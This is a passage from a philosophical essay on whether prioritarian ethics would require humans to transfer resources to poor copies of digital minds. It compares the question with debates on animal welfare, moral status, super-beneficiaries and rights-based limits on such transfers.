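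The appeal to liberty is much weaker when a company does the copying. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that creates a brain emulation, Emma, and sells her services. Raising children is an important part of a good life for many humans, but a company has no welfare, so creating Emma cannot be good for it in that way. Bradley and Saad also deny that respect for personal autonomy supports the company. OpenMind admits that Emma could be dangerous and that keeping people safe would mean restricting her own freedom to reproduce.

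### Who should support minds made for profit

The human in the earlier examples did nothing to bring the copies into existence. Often someone else would have created them and made money from it, and it seems unfair to make a bystander provide for the copies.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling that costs its owner $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner replies that the robot owes its life to the owner and should be grateful for the time it has had.

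Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was 18, and his life was happy, but neither fact excuses them. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who create a humanlike AI owe it more than they owe a human stranger, and must support it or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They think someone who buys and launches an AI, or takes one over from a previous caretaker, has the same duty.

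Bostrom and Shulman likewise assign duties both to the original developer and to whoever causes a copy to exist. If one company trained a model and a customer started a copy, both would be responsible, and the law would have to divide the cost between them. The simplest way might be to charge the developer, who could then raise the price of each copy.

*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* gives two reasons to enforce such duties by law. Most parents support their children without being forced to, but developers have no inborn tendency to care for digital minds and may not recognise that they have made any. Market prices also don't reflect harm to the minds themselves, so a sale can benefit the company and its customer but do more harm than good overall.

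Bostrom and Shulman don't regard the minds' agreement to work for next to nothing as an adequate defence for an owner. A designer could engineer the agreement, or the market could reward one unusually compliant individual for copying itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

A copy at a welfare of 5 has the same priority weight whether its owner is a billionaire or bankrupt, and it gains the same amount whoever pays. The creator's duty affects who should pay first. Similarly, a government can pursue an absent parent for child support while making sure that the child eats in the meantime. Making the owner pay also stops the feedback where it starts, since each poor copy would cost the person deciding whether to make it.

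If the owner can't pay, the cost falls back on everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's AIs share responsibility for the harm. On that view, citizens who let companies make minds without posting a bond are partly responsible for the resulting harm, though citizens who opposed the policy could still object to paying.

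Some poor copies would have no rich creator. The contract lawyer who allows her own copying ends up on the same $1,100 as her copies, so she couldn't support them. In Hanson's 1994 essay, a copy may borrow the price of its brain and body, and requiring the lender to support it would work better than requiring its creator to. A lender who had to support copies that fell into poverty would finance fewer copies.

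### Whether the claimant is the copy or its family

All the calculations so far have treated each copy as a separate claimant, but a million copies could count as one claimant under a different choice of unit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the legal version of this issue with an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network and might count as one agent or seventeen. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several possible units, including the model, each running instance of it, and what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a "thread", a series of instances that handle the same conversation in turn.

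When aid keeps minds running or relieves their suffering, it seems right to count each running copy separately. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that copies with the same memories, beliefs and goals have the same interests, but still treat each copy as a separate candidate for welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. Pain in two identical copies would then be twice as bad as pain in one. Working copies wouldn't stay identical for long anyway, because they would have different clients and form different memories.

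Other kinds of claim may not multiply with copying. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, uses the case of a killer to consider what people deserve after one person divides into several. Similarly, if a client owes a lawyer $1,000 and the lawyer is then replaced by ten copies, the client presumably doesn't owe $10,000. But ten copies need ten times as much hardware as one, so claims based on need do grow with the number of copies.

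Even if every copy counts separately, each would have a weaker claim if its lifetime welfare included the past it remembers. Suppose the original had a welfare of 40 before the copying and each copy has gained 5 since. If a copy is a new individual, its lifetime welfare is 5, but if it continues the original's life, its lifetime welfare is 45. With a weight of 1/*w*, where *w* is lifetime welfare, its claim is one-ninth as strong in the second case. Copies of people who had long and happy lives might then have no special priority, however poor the copies were.

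An AI could also abuse a rule that counts each copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that can divide and merge at will. On 31 October it is one individual. The next day it splits into a million, each of which applies for unemployment benefit and receives a cookie. The day after that, they all vote and then merge back into one individual with a million cookies. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel pairs this creature with the utility monster, which exploits theories that maximise total welfare. The fission-fusion monster instead exploits rules that give each individual an equal share.

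For voting, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who made duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. That wouldn't work for aid, because a copy can have a millionth of a vote without obvious harm but can't keep running on a millionth of its running costs. A better defence against copying to get more aid would be to give help that recipients must use while they are separate, such as a day of hardware time. If copies could never merge, they couldn't pool their aid in one mind, so their separate needs would be harder to dismiss as a trick.

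The huge clans of poor copies in *Em Redistribution* raise a different doubt about counting each copy. Aid based on individual income would favour these clans over the descendants of less successful humans. Hanson expects many ordinary humans to pay to create only a few ems and give them far more than a subsistence income.

Suppose a clan has a million ems, each with an income of $1,100 a year, while an ordinary human has an income of $50,000 and five ems with $20,000 each. The clan's total income is $1.1 billion and the human's family has $150,000, but a system based on individual income would tax the family to support the clan.

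Governments already treat large human families this way, though it sounds perverse for digital minds. A poor woman with 500 cousins can claim the same benefits as a poor woman with none, and nobody thinks she should be refused because her great-grandparents had many descendants. Similarly, a clan's $1.1 billion has to run a million minds, and the clan's size doesn't make any of them less poor. On a prioritarian view, the claim belongs to the individual copy because the copy has a life that can go well or badly, and the clan does not.

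The clan would matter if its members shared their wealth. Many benefit systems count a whole household's income, because people who live together usually support each other. Hanson expects clans to deal with inequality among their members, partly because members would be more alike and closer than human siblings are. A clan with a common fund of $5 billion could give each of its million members $5,000, and the government would have good reason to ask it to do so before taxing anyone else.

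A clan might also be responsible for its size in a way that a human family is not. Nobody decides how many cousins a person will have, but a clan could decide to double its membership, knowing that the new members would be poor. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did when they were younger. On that view, the clan might have to post the bond for each new copy, while each copy kept its own claim to aid.

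The clan might reply that its new members had consented, since each would remember agreeing to the copying. This distinguishes them from human children, who can't remember agreeing to be born, and people who think we should bear the consequences of our own choices may think the copy has a weaker claim. For a prioritarian, the copy's memory of the choice does not change its priority weight, because having made the choice does not make the copy better off.

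## The same problem in the ethics of animals

The argument about poor copies has an older counterpart about animals. A mouse's life can go well or badly, it usually goes much less well than a human's, and there are many mice. If the worse off have priority whoever they are, mice seem to have a stronger claim to human resources than most humans do. Hardly anyone believes this, and philosophers have tried several ways of avoiding the conclusion. Most of these do not weaken the claims of copies, and some would rank humans below digital minds with greater capacities.

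### Vallentyne's Problematic Conclusion

Peter Vallentyne set out the problem in *Of Mice and Men* (2005), a paper on equality and animals. The argument has four premises:

1. Mice have welfare, and a unit of it matters as much as a unit of human welfare.
2. We should make welfare more equal, or give priority to those who have less of it.
3. Most mice have far less welfare than most humans.
4. Humans could raise the welfare of mice by giving up resources.

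Together these seem to require humans to transfer a large share of their resources to mice. The philosopher Catia Faria explains in *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* that Vallentyne called this a "Problematic Conclusion" because treating human and animal welfare alike is so counterintuitive.

The size of the transfer depends on the fourth premise. Suppose a human has a lifetime welfare of 50 and a mouse has 5, as we stipulated for the human and the poor copy in earlier examples. With a priority weight of 1/*w*, a unit of welfare matters ten times as much for the mouse. But it may be hard to give a mouse much welfare. Shelly Kagan discusses the problem at length in *How to Count Animals* (2019), but he can suggest only things like leaving out expensive cheese for mice and carrots for rabbits. If a unit of resources would add 1 to the human's welfare and 0.05 to the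 mouse's, the human's claim is 1/50, or 0.02, and the mouse's is 0.05/5, or 0.01, so the human gets the unit.

In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2021) makes this point in reply to Kagan and adds that the worst-off humans may be worse off than the worst-off animals, because the capacities that let humans flourish probably also let them suffer more.

These replies weaken the case for transfers to mice much more than the case for transfers to copies. The poor copy had a stronger claim under the next-unit test partly because it gained ten times as much from each unit as the human did. But mice do resemble copies in that more food usually means more of them, so aid might not leave each mouse better off for long.

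### Accepting the transfers

Faria accepts the conclusion. Faria argues that equality matters among all individuals whose lives can go well or badly, which includes every being that can feel. A principle of equality that covered only humans would not be egalitarian, just as a rule to maximise welfare only on Wednesdays would not be utilitarian. Faria grants that the transfers would demand a lot of humans, but attributes this to how badly animals fare, not to the principle.

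*Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals* (Pacheco Faria, 2014) likewise concludes that prioritarians must put animals' interests first because animals are the worst off. *Egalitarianism and Animals* (Horta, 2016) also gives animals priority, on egalitarian grounds, and concludes that we should stop exploiting them and help those in the wild.

The advocacy group Animal Ethics estimates that humans kill 80 billion land vertebrates and between 1 and 3 trillion fish a year. It adds that most wild animals die soon after birth, with little time for any good experiences. It concludes that helping animals would be more important even if the same resources could do more for humans. That goes further than most prioritarian views. If benefits are weighted by 1/*w*, a human at welfare level 50 has a stronger claim than a mouse at level 5 whenever the human would gain more than ten times as much. Only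 absolute priority to the worse off would favour the mouse no matter how much more the human would gain.

Anyone who accepts transfers to mice because mice can feel has no obvious reason to refuse them to copies that can feel, and may have less reason to limit transfers to the copies. Persson (1993), in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, argues that nobody deserves a worse life because of something beyond their control, and nobody chooses their species. Persson concludes that justice favours making the lives of humans and other apes equally good for those living them, but also accepts a principle of benevolence, which favours more welfare overall. If raising the average ape to the human level would reduce welfare elsewhere too much, we need not do it.

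Benevolence would not limit transfers to a poor copy in the same way. In the earlier example with one human and one copy, the first 4.1 units raised total welfare and made the two equally well off. Justice and benevolence would conflict only after that, when further transfers would still raise the total but leave the human worse off than the copy.

Persson discusses the suggestion that justice doesn't apply to some animals at all. Fish and reptiles may remember so little that their experiences at different times don't form a unified life, in which case it might make no sense to call it unjust that one fish's life is worse. Persson is not convinced, and the suggestion wouldn't exclude an em copy anyway, since it would remember decades of human life. It might exclude an AI system that had experiences but kept no memory of one conversation in the next.

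### Judging mice by the lives open to them

Tatjana Višak (2017) uses the argument about mice to criticise theories of welfare. Suppose a theory implies that the best possible life contains 10 units of welfare for a mouse and 100 for a human. A mouse at 9 is doing almost as well as a mouse can, while a human at 30 has a fairly poor life for a human. A prioritarian who could give one more unit to either would choose the mouse. Višak finds this so implausible that she rejects any theory of welfare that puts animals so far below humans. On a theory that avoided the problem, a thriving mouse might be about as well off as a thriving human.

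But Višak's argument gives no special reason to blame the theory of welfare, because the result follows from that theory together with a principle of distribution, and either could be wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* makes a similar point about an estimate that chickens and humans can have roughly equal welfare at any given time. Utilitarians who accepted that estimate would probably have to move a great deal of money to animals. Rethink Priorities argues that someone who finds this unbelievable should blame utilitarianism, not the estimate. Similarly, how well a mouse's life goes seems to be a fact about the mouse, which can't depend on how much humans would have to give up as a result.

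Even if Višak is right, the argument helps only with animals that are already thriving, and a poor em copy would not be thriving. It has the capacities of the human whose brain it came from, so the best life open to it is at least as good as a human's, and at 5 it is far below that. The argument might apply to a designed mind whose capacities allowed for nothing better than a contented week of simple work.

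Vallentyne's own solution, according to Faria, is to keep the theory of welfare but equalise "fortune" instead of welfare. Fortune is welfare judged relative to an individual's cognitive capacities. Jeff McMahan has developed a related idea in work on cognitive disability. In a simple version, fortune is an individual's welfare as a share of the highest welfare they could attain. A mouse at 5 out of a possible 10 is then as fortunate as a human at 50 out of a possible 100, so the human owes the mouse nothing.

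Faria's main objection is that the proposal also applies to humans. People with severe cognitive disabilities would need less welfare to count as equally fortunate, so their interests would count for less than the similar interests of other people. This seems especially wrong when they are suffering. Faria also objects that the proposal would give unequal weight to the similar interests of rational agents with different cognitive capacities. Treating everyone above some threshold of capacity alike would avoid the second problem, but Faria knows of no threshold that isn't arbitrary. Even the capacity for moral agency, an obvious candidate, comes in degrees.

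Judging by fortune would strengthen the poor copy's claim relative to the mouse's. The copy's life is worth 5 out of a possible 100, so its fortune is 5%, compared with 50% for the human and the mouse. But a company could easily abuse this standard. If it altered the copy so that the copy's best possible life was worth only 10, the copy's fortune would rise to 50% even though its life had not improved. Vallentyne distinguishes capacities, which a being can use now, from potentials, which it would have to develop first. If only present capacities counted, the copy would have no complaint on grounds of fortune, even if a simple software update could restore what the company had removed.

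### Giving mice a lower moral status

Kagan proposes instead that mice have a lower moral status than humans. Kagan is arguing against "unitarians", who think that every being that matters morally has the same status. They can still justify saving a human before a mouse, because the human usually has more welfare to lose, but they have more trouble with distribution. We would find it extremely troubling if vast numbers of people had as little welfare as mice while a few lived as well as humans do now. In a passage that Crummett quotes, Kagan finds it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that the same gap between mice and people is objectionable in itself. Kagan concludes that mice must have a different status.

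Kagan applies distributive principles to mice as well as people, because it is hard to see why distribution would matter greatly for people and not at all for animals. But he thinks the principles should take status into account. A sufficiency floor, for example, would be lower for a mouse. If the human floor is 20 and the mouse floor is 2, a mouse at 5 has enough. A mouse at 1 falls short by 1 unit, whereas by the human standard it would fall short by 19.

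Priority weights can reflect status in a similar way. Suppose a mouse has a tenth of a human's status. Dividing the mouse's welfare by its status turns 5 into 50, so the mouse no longer counts as worse off than the human, and its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Kagan also holds that a unit of welfare counts for less in a being of lower status, so we multiply the mouse's gain by a tenth. The mouse's claim to one more unit of welfare is then 0.002, a tenth of the human's.

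Critics have replied that intuitions about mice are unreliable. People notice happiness and independence more easily in other humans than in animals, and they tend to attribute an animal's limitations to its nature even when its living conditions are the cause. They also have a strong motive to rank animals low, since they would otherwise have to change how they eat and live. Kagan could try to correct for this by giving animals somewhat more weight than seems right, but people would have to use the same biased intuitions to decide how much more. Companies that profited from digital minds would have similar motives to rank them low.

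Crummett argues that Kagan's reasoning also causes trouble for Kagan's own view. The elves of fantasy stories have much the same psychological capacities as humans but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, elves and humans would therefore have about the same status. Since humans are so much worse off, prioritarians and egalitarians should heavily favour them over elves, but readers of these stories don't usually think so. Crummett also gives the real example of Greenland sharks, which live three to five hundred years, and mice, which live only one or two. Assuming that sharks and mice have similar mental capacities, few people would want a zookeeper to improve the mouse enclosure to make up for the mice's shorter lives if the same work would benefit the sharks much more.

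Crummett explains the intuition about mice by suggesting that people care less about inequality when nature has caused it. If they are right, the inequality between humans and mice may be acceptable even if both have the same status, and Kagan need not rank mice lower. If they are wrong, we have less reason to trust the intuition, on which Kagan's argument depends.

Even if Kagan's view is right about mice, it would not lower a poor em copy's claim. Kagan holds that status depends mainly on psychological capacities, and a faithful copy has human ones. A company also couldn't reduce a copy to the status of a mouse by disabling its abilities, because Kagan gives some weight to capacities that a being could still develop or could have had. For this reason, a human born with irreversible brain damage probably has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, and so would a copy that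 its owner had impaired.

The copy would also have the same sufficiency floor as a human, since Kagan bases floors on capacities, but people might think its floor was lower. Crummett points out that our sense of a good enough life depends partly on how long members of a species normally live. An elf would think that someone who dies at eighty has missed out on a decent life, but we don't. If most copies ran for only an afternoon, people might come to think that an afternoon was enough for a copy. On Kagan's account they would be mistaken, because the copy was as capable as anyone of using a full human lifetime.

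### Digital minds that might outrank humans

If greater capacities give humans a higher status than mice, even greater capacities could give some digital minds a higher status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Kagan accepts that superior beings would count for more than humans, though they would still have strong duties to us.

The table applies the status adjustment to four beings, again with stipulated numbers. Each being has a claim to one more unit of welfare, with a weight of 1/*w*.

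| Being | Welfare | Status | Welfare ÷ status | Claim if status is equal | Claim adjusted for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mouse | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Poor em copy | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Superhuman digital mind | 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Adjusting for status stops the mouse from taking priority over the human and makes no difference to the copy. But it also moves the superhuman mind from the weakest claim to the strongest, although that mind is four times as well off as the human. Sufficiency floors that rise in proportion to status have the same problem. If the human floor is 20, the superhuman mind's floor is 200, so a human at 21 would have enough while a superhuman mind at 150 would not.

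A higher status could also undo the protection that priority gave humans in the first example of a super-beneficiary. In that example, the human's claim was five times as strong as the super-beneficiary's. If the super-beneficiary had ten times the human's status, its claim would be 20 times as strong as the human's. A status about 2.2 times the human's would make the two claims equal.

Anyone who ranks mice below humans but denies that anything could rank above humans needs a threshold above which extra capacity makes no difference to status. Faria's challenge to Vallentyne, to find a threshold that isn't arbitrary, applies here too. Kagan thinks that in practice we should recognise only a few levels of status, perhaps five or six, because people couldn't apply finer distinctions. All ordinary humans would then share a level with digital minds that were only a little more capable, but a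 vastly more capable mind could still qualify for a higher one.

Better-off digital minds could use Kagan's argument against us. Crummett imagines an elf philosopher who reasons that if humans and elves were equal in status, elves would have to make enormous sacrifices for short-lived humans. The elf thinks elves obviously have no such duty, and concludes that humans must have a lower status. A digital mind that expected to live for thousands of years could reason the same way. Most humans would reject that argument, which should make them more cautious about using it against mice.

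One way to protect humans from animals' claims doesn't depend on status. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, examines the principle that no number of tiny benefits can outweigh an enormously larger one. Many people would save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. If even the best thing that could happen to a shrimp is tiny compared with a human life, no number of shrimp could outweigh one human.

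Lohmar rejects the principle because of what it would imply if some beings could have far greater welfare than we can. Suppose we could either give one such being a benefit a million times larger than any human could receive, or use the same resources to give each of a billion humans the greatest benefit they could receive. Helping the humans would do about a thousand times as much good in total, but the principle would still require us to help the one being.

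The principle would rarely disadvantage em copies. An em could gain as much from extra decades of life as a human could, and that benefit wouldn't be tiny. The principle would favour saving a human's life only over very small gains, such as an extra minute of life for each of a billion copies.

### How copies differ from mice

A copy's poverty would result from decisions about wages, ownership and deletion, whereas wild mice live short lives mostly for natural reasons, and humans neither made them nor put them to work. If Crummett is right that people object less to natural inequality, they should find the gap between humans and copies harder to accept than the gap between humans and mice. Crummett gives a version of the elf example in which elves live longer only because society gives them resources that it denies to humans, and that inequality does seem unjust. Copies whose owners erased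 them after a week would be in much the same position as those humans.

Philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a disadvantage should matter. Social egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson object to inequalities that come from an unjust hierarchy, but not to natural advantages. They could dismiss the mouse's complaint and still take the copy's seriously. Luck egalitarians object to any disadvantage beyond a person's control, so they would also accept the copy's complaint. For prioritarians, the cause doesn't affect how much a benefit matters. Animal Ethics, for instance, holds that wild animals have priority whether or not humans are responsible for their suffering.

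Copies would also take part in the economy. In the comments on Faria's post, a reader Faria calls Andrew argues that justice applies to institutions, and that only beings that can take part in them can claim a share of what they produce. Faria replies that animals count because human institutions impose burdens on them. Copies would meet Andrew's condition without that reply, since an em lawyer that serves clients and pays for its own hardware takes part at least as fully as a human who lives on investments.

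The argument's first premise, that the beings in question have welfare at all, is much better supported for mice than for digital minds. Persson considers it safe to attribute consciousness to chimpanzees because their bodies and behaviour are so similar to ours, and is inclined to extend this to all vertebrates, including mice. An em would share our behaviour and the functional organisation of our brains, but not our biology. A language model trained on human writing might describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any.

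Farmed animals are more like copied digital minds than wild mice are. People breed them for profit and replace them when that is cheaper than keeping them alive. Chickens raised for meat could live for years, but farmers usually slaughter them at a few weeks old. Kagan gives these animals a lower moral status than humans but still calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" (quoted in Crummett). A company that made digital minds miserable could not excuse itself just by showing that they had a lower moral status than humans.

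## Whether priority protects humans only contingently

A view like Kagan's protects humans from the claims of mice because of the kind of beings humans are. Priority weights protect humans only contingently, when they are badly off enough compared with whoever else could have the resources. Humans would lose this protection if they were much better off or the digital minds were much worse off.

### What contingent protection means

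Because of anonymity, whenever priority favours a human over a digital mind, swapping their positions would make it favour the digital mind by the same margin. In the first super-beneficiary example, the swap puts the human at 5,000 and the digital mind at 50. Such a human may be possible, since Shulman and Bostrom think advanced technology could greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in human lives too, although this might cost more than building a new digital mind with the same advantage.

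Leaving digital minds out of the calculation would prevent priority from favouring them over humans when they are worse off, but the exclusion would then protect humans, and the priority weights would add nothing to that protection.

Under prioritarianism, a human's priority weight depends only on that human's own level. Under theories that weight people by rank, it also depends on how well off others are. Suppose a human could rise from 50 to 54 if a rich digital mind fell from 100 to 90, while a third being far away stayed at the same level. Suppose also that the worst off of the three gets a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best off 1. With these figures, which come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change is an improvement if the third being is at 70 but makes things worse if that being is at 10. Under rank weighting, a badly off digital copy on another planet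 could therefore weaken a human's claim even if nobody could help the copy. Prioritarians may disagree about whether the human should get the 4 units, since that depends on how steep their weights are, but the third being's level can't change their answer.

Priority gives everyone some protection against ending up worse off than others, because each loss increases the weight given to the next one. But it does not specially protect advantages people already have, such as the one a human at 50 is trying to keep against claims from copies at 5.

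Even the protection against ending up worse off is partial, since a super-beneficiary that gained enough could still outweigh the human. Parfit discusses a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent must choose between a city with treatment for a sick child and a suburb that would suit a healthy one. Nagel thinks the sick child's need is more urgent but "not necessarily decisive". Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A weight of 1/*w* favours the suburb, because the healthy child's gain of 25% outweighs the sick child's loss of 10%. A weight of 1/*w*² only just favours the city.

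Prioritarians accept the Pigou-Dalton principle for advantages, which says that an outcome is better if a better-off individual loses some welfare, a worse-off one gains the same amount, and the gap between them shrinks. When the transfer is from a better-off human to a worse-off digital mind, the human's loss still counts against it, but only according to the size of the loss and how well off the human is. It makes no difference that the human had the welfare first.

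Suppose instead that a fire brings the human down from 50 to 5 and leaves the copies as they were. People who think inequality is bad in itself have to grant that this is an improvement in one respect, a problem Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians think the fire makes things worse and is not an improvement in any respect.

### When super-beneficiaries would pay first

The examples so far have mostly compared humans with either super-beneficiaries or poor copies, but a future population could contain both. Suppose super-beneficiaries are at 5,000 and gain 20 from a unit of resources, humans are at 50 and gain 1, and copies are at 5 and gain 10. These numbers are again stipulated. The middle columns of the table show the moral value of giving one unit to each.

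| Priority weight | Super-beneficiary | Human | Copy | Who gives up resources first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 20 | 1 | 10 | Human, down to 0 |
| 1/√*w* | 0.28 | 0.14 | 4.5 | Human, down to 12.5 |
| 1/*w* | 0.004 | 0.02 | 2 | Super-beneficiary, down to 1,000 |
| 1/*w*² | 0.0000008 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | Super-beneficiary, down to 224 |

With a weight of 1/*w*, the super-beneficiary has the weakest claim, so it gives up resources first. If there are enough copies, it keeps giving up resources until its *w* has fallen to 1,000. Its next unit is then worth 20/1,000, or 0.02, the same as the human's.

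If welfare is proportional to resources, a weight of 1/*w* explains this order. Each being's efficiency cancels out, so the value of its next unit is 1 divided by the number of units it owns. The super-beneficiary, with 250 units, therefore gives up resources first, followed by the human, with 50, and the copy, with half a unit. Efficiency doesn't cancel out under other weights, which is why a utilitarian would begin with the human.

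The copies, who have very little, have stronger claims than the humans in every row of the table. With shallow weights, the super-beneficiaries also have stronger claims than the humans, because they gain so much from resources. But once *p* is above roughly 0.65, the same threshold as in the first super-beneficiary example, the humans' claims are stronger than the super-beneficiaries', and the super-beneficiaries would have to give up resources before the humans do.

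How much this helps the humans depends on how many copies there are. A super-beneficiary falling from 5,000 to 1,000 gives up 200 units. With a weight of 1/*w*, a copy has a stronger claim than a human until it has 50 units, so 200 units are enough for four copies. If there is a fifth, the human has to give up units too. In the earlier case of one human and 100 copies, the human ended at 1.0. Adding one super-beneficiary would raise that to 3.4, and adding ten would raise it to about 23.

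If the doubters among Caviola and Saad's respondents are right, there may be no super-beneficiaries who could pay in the first decade of digital minds. But with a weight of 1/*w*, where *w* is wealth, a digital mind that wasn't a super-beneficiary would still pay before humans if it owned more than they did.

In Hanson's forecast, humans might be the main payers at first. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson writes that biological humans "could for a while own most of the em world". In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson expects human wealth to keep growing but later to become a small fraction of the total, because humans would invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their returns. Caplan instead thinks humans would own everything, including the ems.

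Even if humans owned only a small share of total wealth, they might still be the first required to give some up. Suppose humans are 0.1% of the population and own 5% of the wealth, while digital minds share the rest equally. The average human then owns more than 50 times as much as the average digital mind, so humans would still pay first. But they would supply most of the money only if they owned most of it. In this example, digital minds would have only about 5% more even if humans gave up everything.

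Priority would favour some humans. Suppose a human without assets or outside support is at 5 and would gain 1 from a unit. With a weight of 1/*w*, the human's claim is 0.2, which is ten times as strong as that of a human at 50 and 50 times as strong as the super-beneficiary's. But a copy at the same level would gain ten times as much from the unit, so its claim would be ten times as strong as the destitute human's. The human would have to wait until the copies had reached 50.

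### Whether contingency is a defect

Suppose someone is sure that sacrificing humanity to a super-beneficiary would be wrong, however much the super-beneficiary would gain. With a weight of 1/*w*, priority opposes the sacrifice in the example above, but only because the humans are at 50 rather than 5,000. If the wrongness of sacrificing humans has nothing to do with their being badly off, then priority gives the right answer for the wrong reason. On this view, the case of the poor copies is a *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that the theory must be false because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

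The strength of the *reductio* depends on why the original sacrifice seemed wrong. Chappell thinks the utility monster objection rests on how absurd it seems to let one individual's interests trump everyone else's. With one human and 100 poor copies, the human is the lone individual. Someone who objected to the monster because it was one creature against a whole population has no similar reason to side with the human, and may have a reason to side with the copies.

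Political philosophers face a similar choice about John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls defined persons, for political purposes, by two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that neither power requires the ability to feel anything, so an AI system without feelings could qualify as a person. Philosophers could treat this as a *reductio* of Rawls's account, offer AI systems the same terms as humans, or rethink what we owe one another. The case for rejecting Rawls's theory seems stronger than the case for rejecting priority, because it is strange to owe justice to something that feels nothing, whereas the poor copies are assumed to have lives that are going badly.

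Defenders of priority reply that its protection of humans is contingent because it is impartial. Arneson's draft paper *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority* begins with the example of a headache. A headache is bad for the person who has it, but anyone else's similar headache is just as bad from an impartial point of view. People care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, but Arneson thinks no reasons support that partiality. Without it, we would be concerned for everyone's welfare, and a prioritarian would give extra weight to people whose lives are going badly. The same reasoning would apply to partiality towards one's species.

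The step that removes partiality is the most open to challenge. Arneson acknowledges that Nagel's version of the argument allows special reasons to promote one's own good alongside the impartial ones. If people have such reasons, they could also have reasons to favour their own community or species.

Arneson gives full and equal moral status to beings whose capacity for rational agency falls within a certain range, and counts a cat's pleasure for less than the same pleasure in one of these beings. An unimpaired em would therefore have full status, while a human with severe dementia might not. His impartiality is narrower than the anonymity assumed here, but it gives humans no extra protection for being human.

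Lara Buchak gives another argument for impartiality, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Buchak asks us to judge a distribution as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it, giving extra weight to the risk of doing badly. With one human and 100 copies, someone judging this way would assume about a 1% chance of being the human, and would care mostly about how the copies fared. Buchak's resulting theory weights people by rank, but it also favours the worse off. A critic could reply that the argument assumes the point in dispute, because someone who thinks humans owe more to each other won't agree to judge the distribution as if they might have been a copy.

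Comparing humans with each other is more useful, because nobody doubts that they all matter. Priority doesn't protect a rich human's advantage over a poor one either. In Arneson's example, Dolores gets a bowl of gelato instead of Felicity because Dolores's life has gone badly. If they had lived each other's lives, Felicity would get it. Hardly anyone sees this as a flaw in the theory. Both have the same contingent protection, which Felicity doesn't need because her life has gone better.

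The 100 copies could be replaced with 100 poor humans, each at 5, who would gain 10 from every unit because the medicine they need is cheap. The rich human still starts with 50 units, and the poor humans have half a unit each. With a weight of 1/*w*, the rich human would again end up with only about one unit. Many people would find that far too demanding. If so, they object to how much priority can require of one individual when many others are in need, and they would have the same objection in a world without digital minds.

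Others will accept the transfers to poor humans but reject the same transfers to copies. They believe that being human matters in its own right, or that humans owe more to one another, and they need to defend that belief directly. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone tempted by this belief to consider how people have used similar views to justify oppressing other humans, and whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

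The comparison supports the defenders of priority. Contingent protection for humans looks like a flaw only if we expected the theory to guarantee one group's position, which its supporters never promised. But the contingency does give anyone worried about humanity's future a good reason not to rely on priority alone.

### From better outcomes to permissible transfers

Prioritarianism only ranks outcomes, so we need a further principle to decide what people must or may do. Arneson points out that the ranking has no role on a strict libertarian view, which forbids acts that violate someone's rights and allows all others. The ranking affects what we should do only if morality includes some duty to bring about better outcomes.

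How much the human with 50 units would have to give to the 100 copies therefore depends on the strength of that duty. On the libertarian view, the human may keep everything. If the duty were to give away a tenth, the human would give 5 units, which would raise each copy from 5 to 5.5. Arneson favours a simple consequentialism on which the right act is always the one with the best outcome. With a weight of 1/*w*, the human would have to give up about 49 units on this view. All three views are compatible with the same priority weights.

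Property rights protect only what someone already owns. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans could lose out even if nobody violated their rights, because digital minds might have stronger claims to state aid, natural resources and other scarce goods. If someone discovered a large unowned energy source, a human with a right to keep 50 units would have no similar right to a share of it. A prioritarian could then give it all to the copies without taking anything from anyone.

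Rights would also limit what humans could do to copies. If a copy is a person with rights, an owner who forces it to work and keeps its earnings has wronged it. The owner's wealth would then include money that belonged to the copy, and even a strict libertarian could require the owner to repay it. Human property would therefore be hardest to defend on grounds of rights in Caplan's version of the future, in which humans own the ems and the ems own nothing. A human who had honestly earned 50 units before any ems existed would have a much stronger claim to keep them.

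Shulman and Bostrom suggest that protecting human property could be a wise practical compromise under moral uncertainty, even if it isn't ideal in theory. They compare giving super-beneficiaries everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. A total utilitarian would consider the second option almost as good. For humans, it could be at least 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be much larger.

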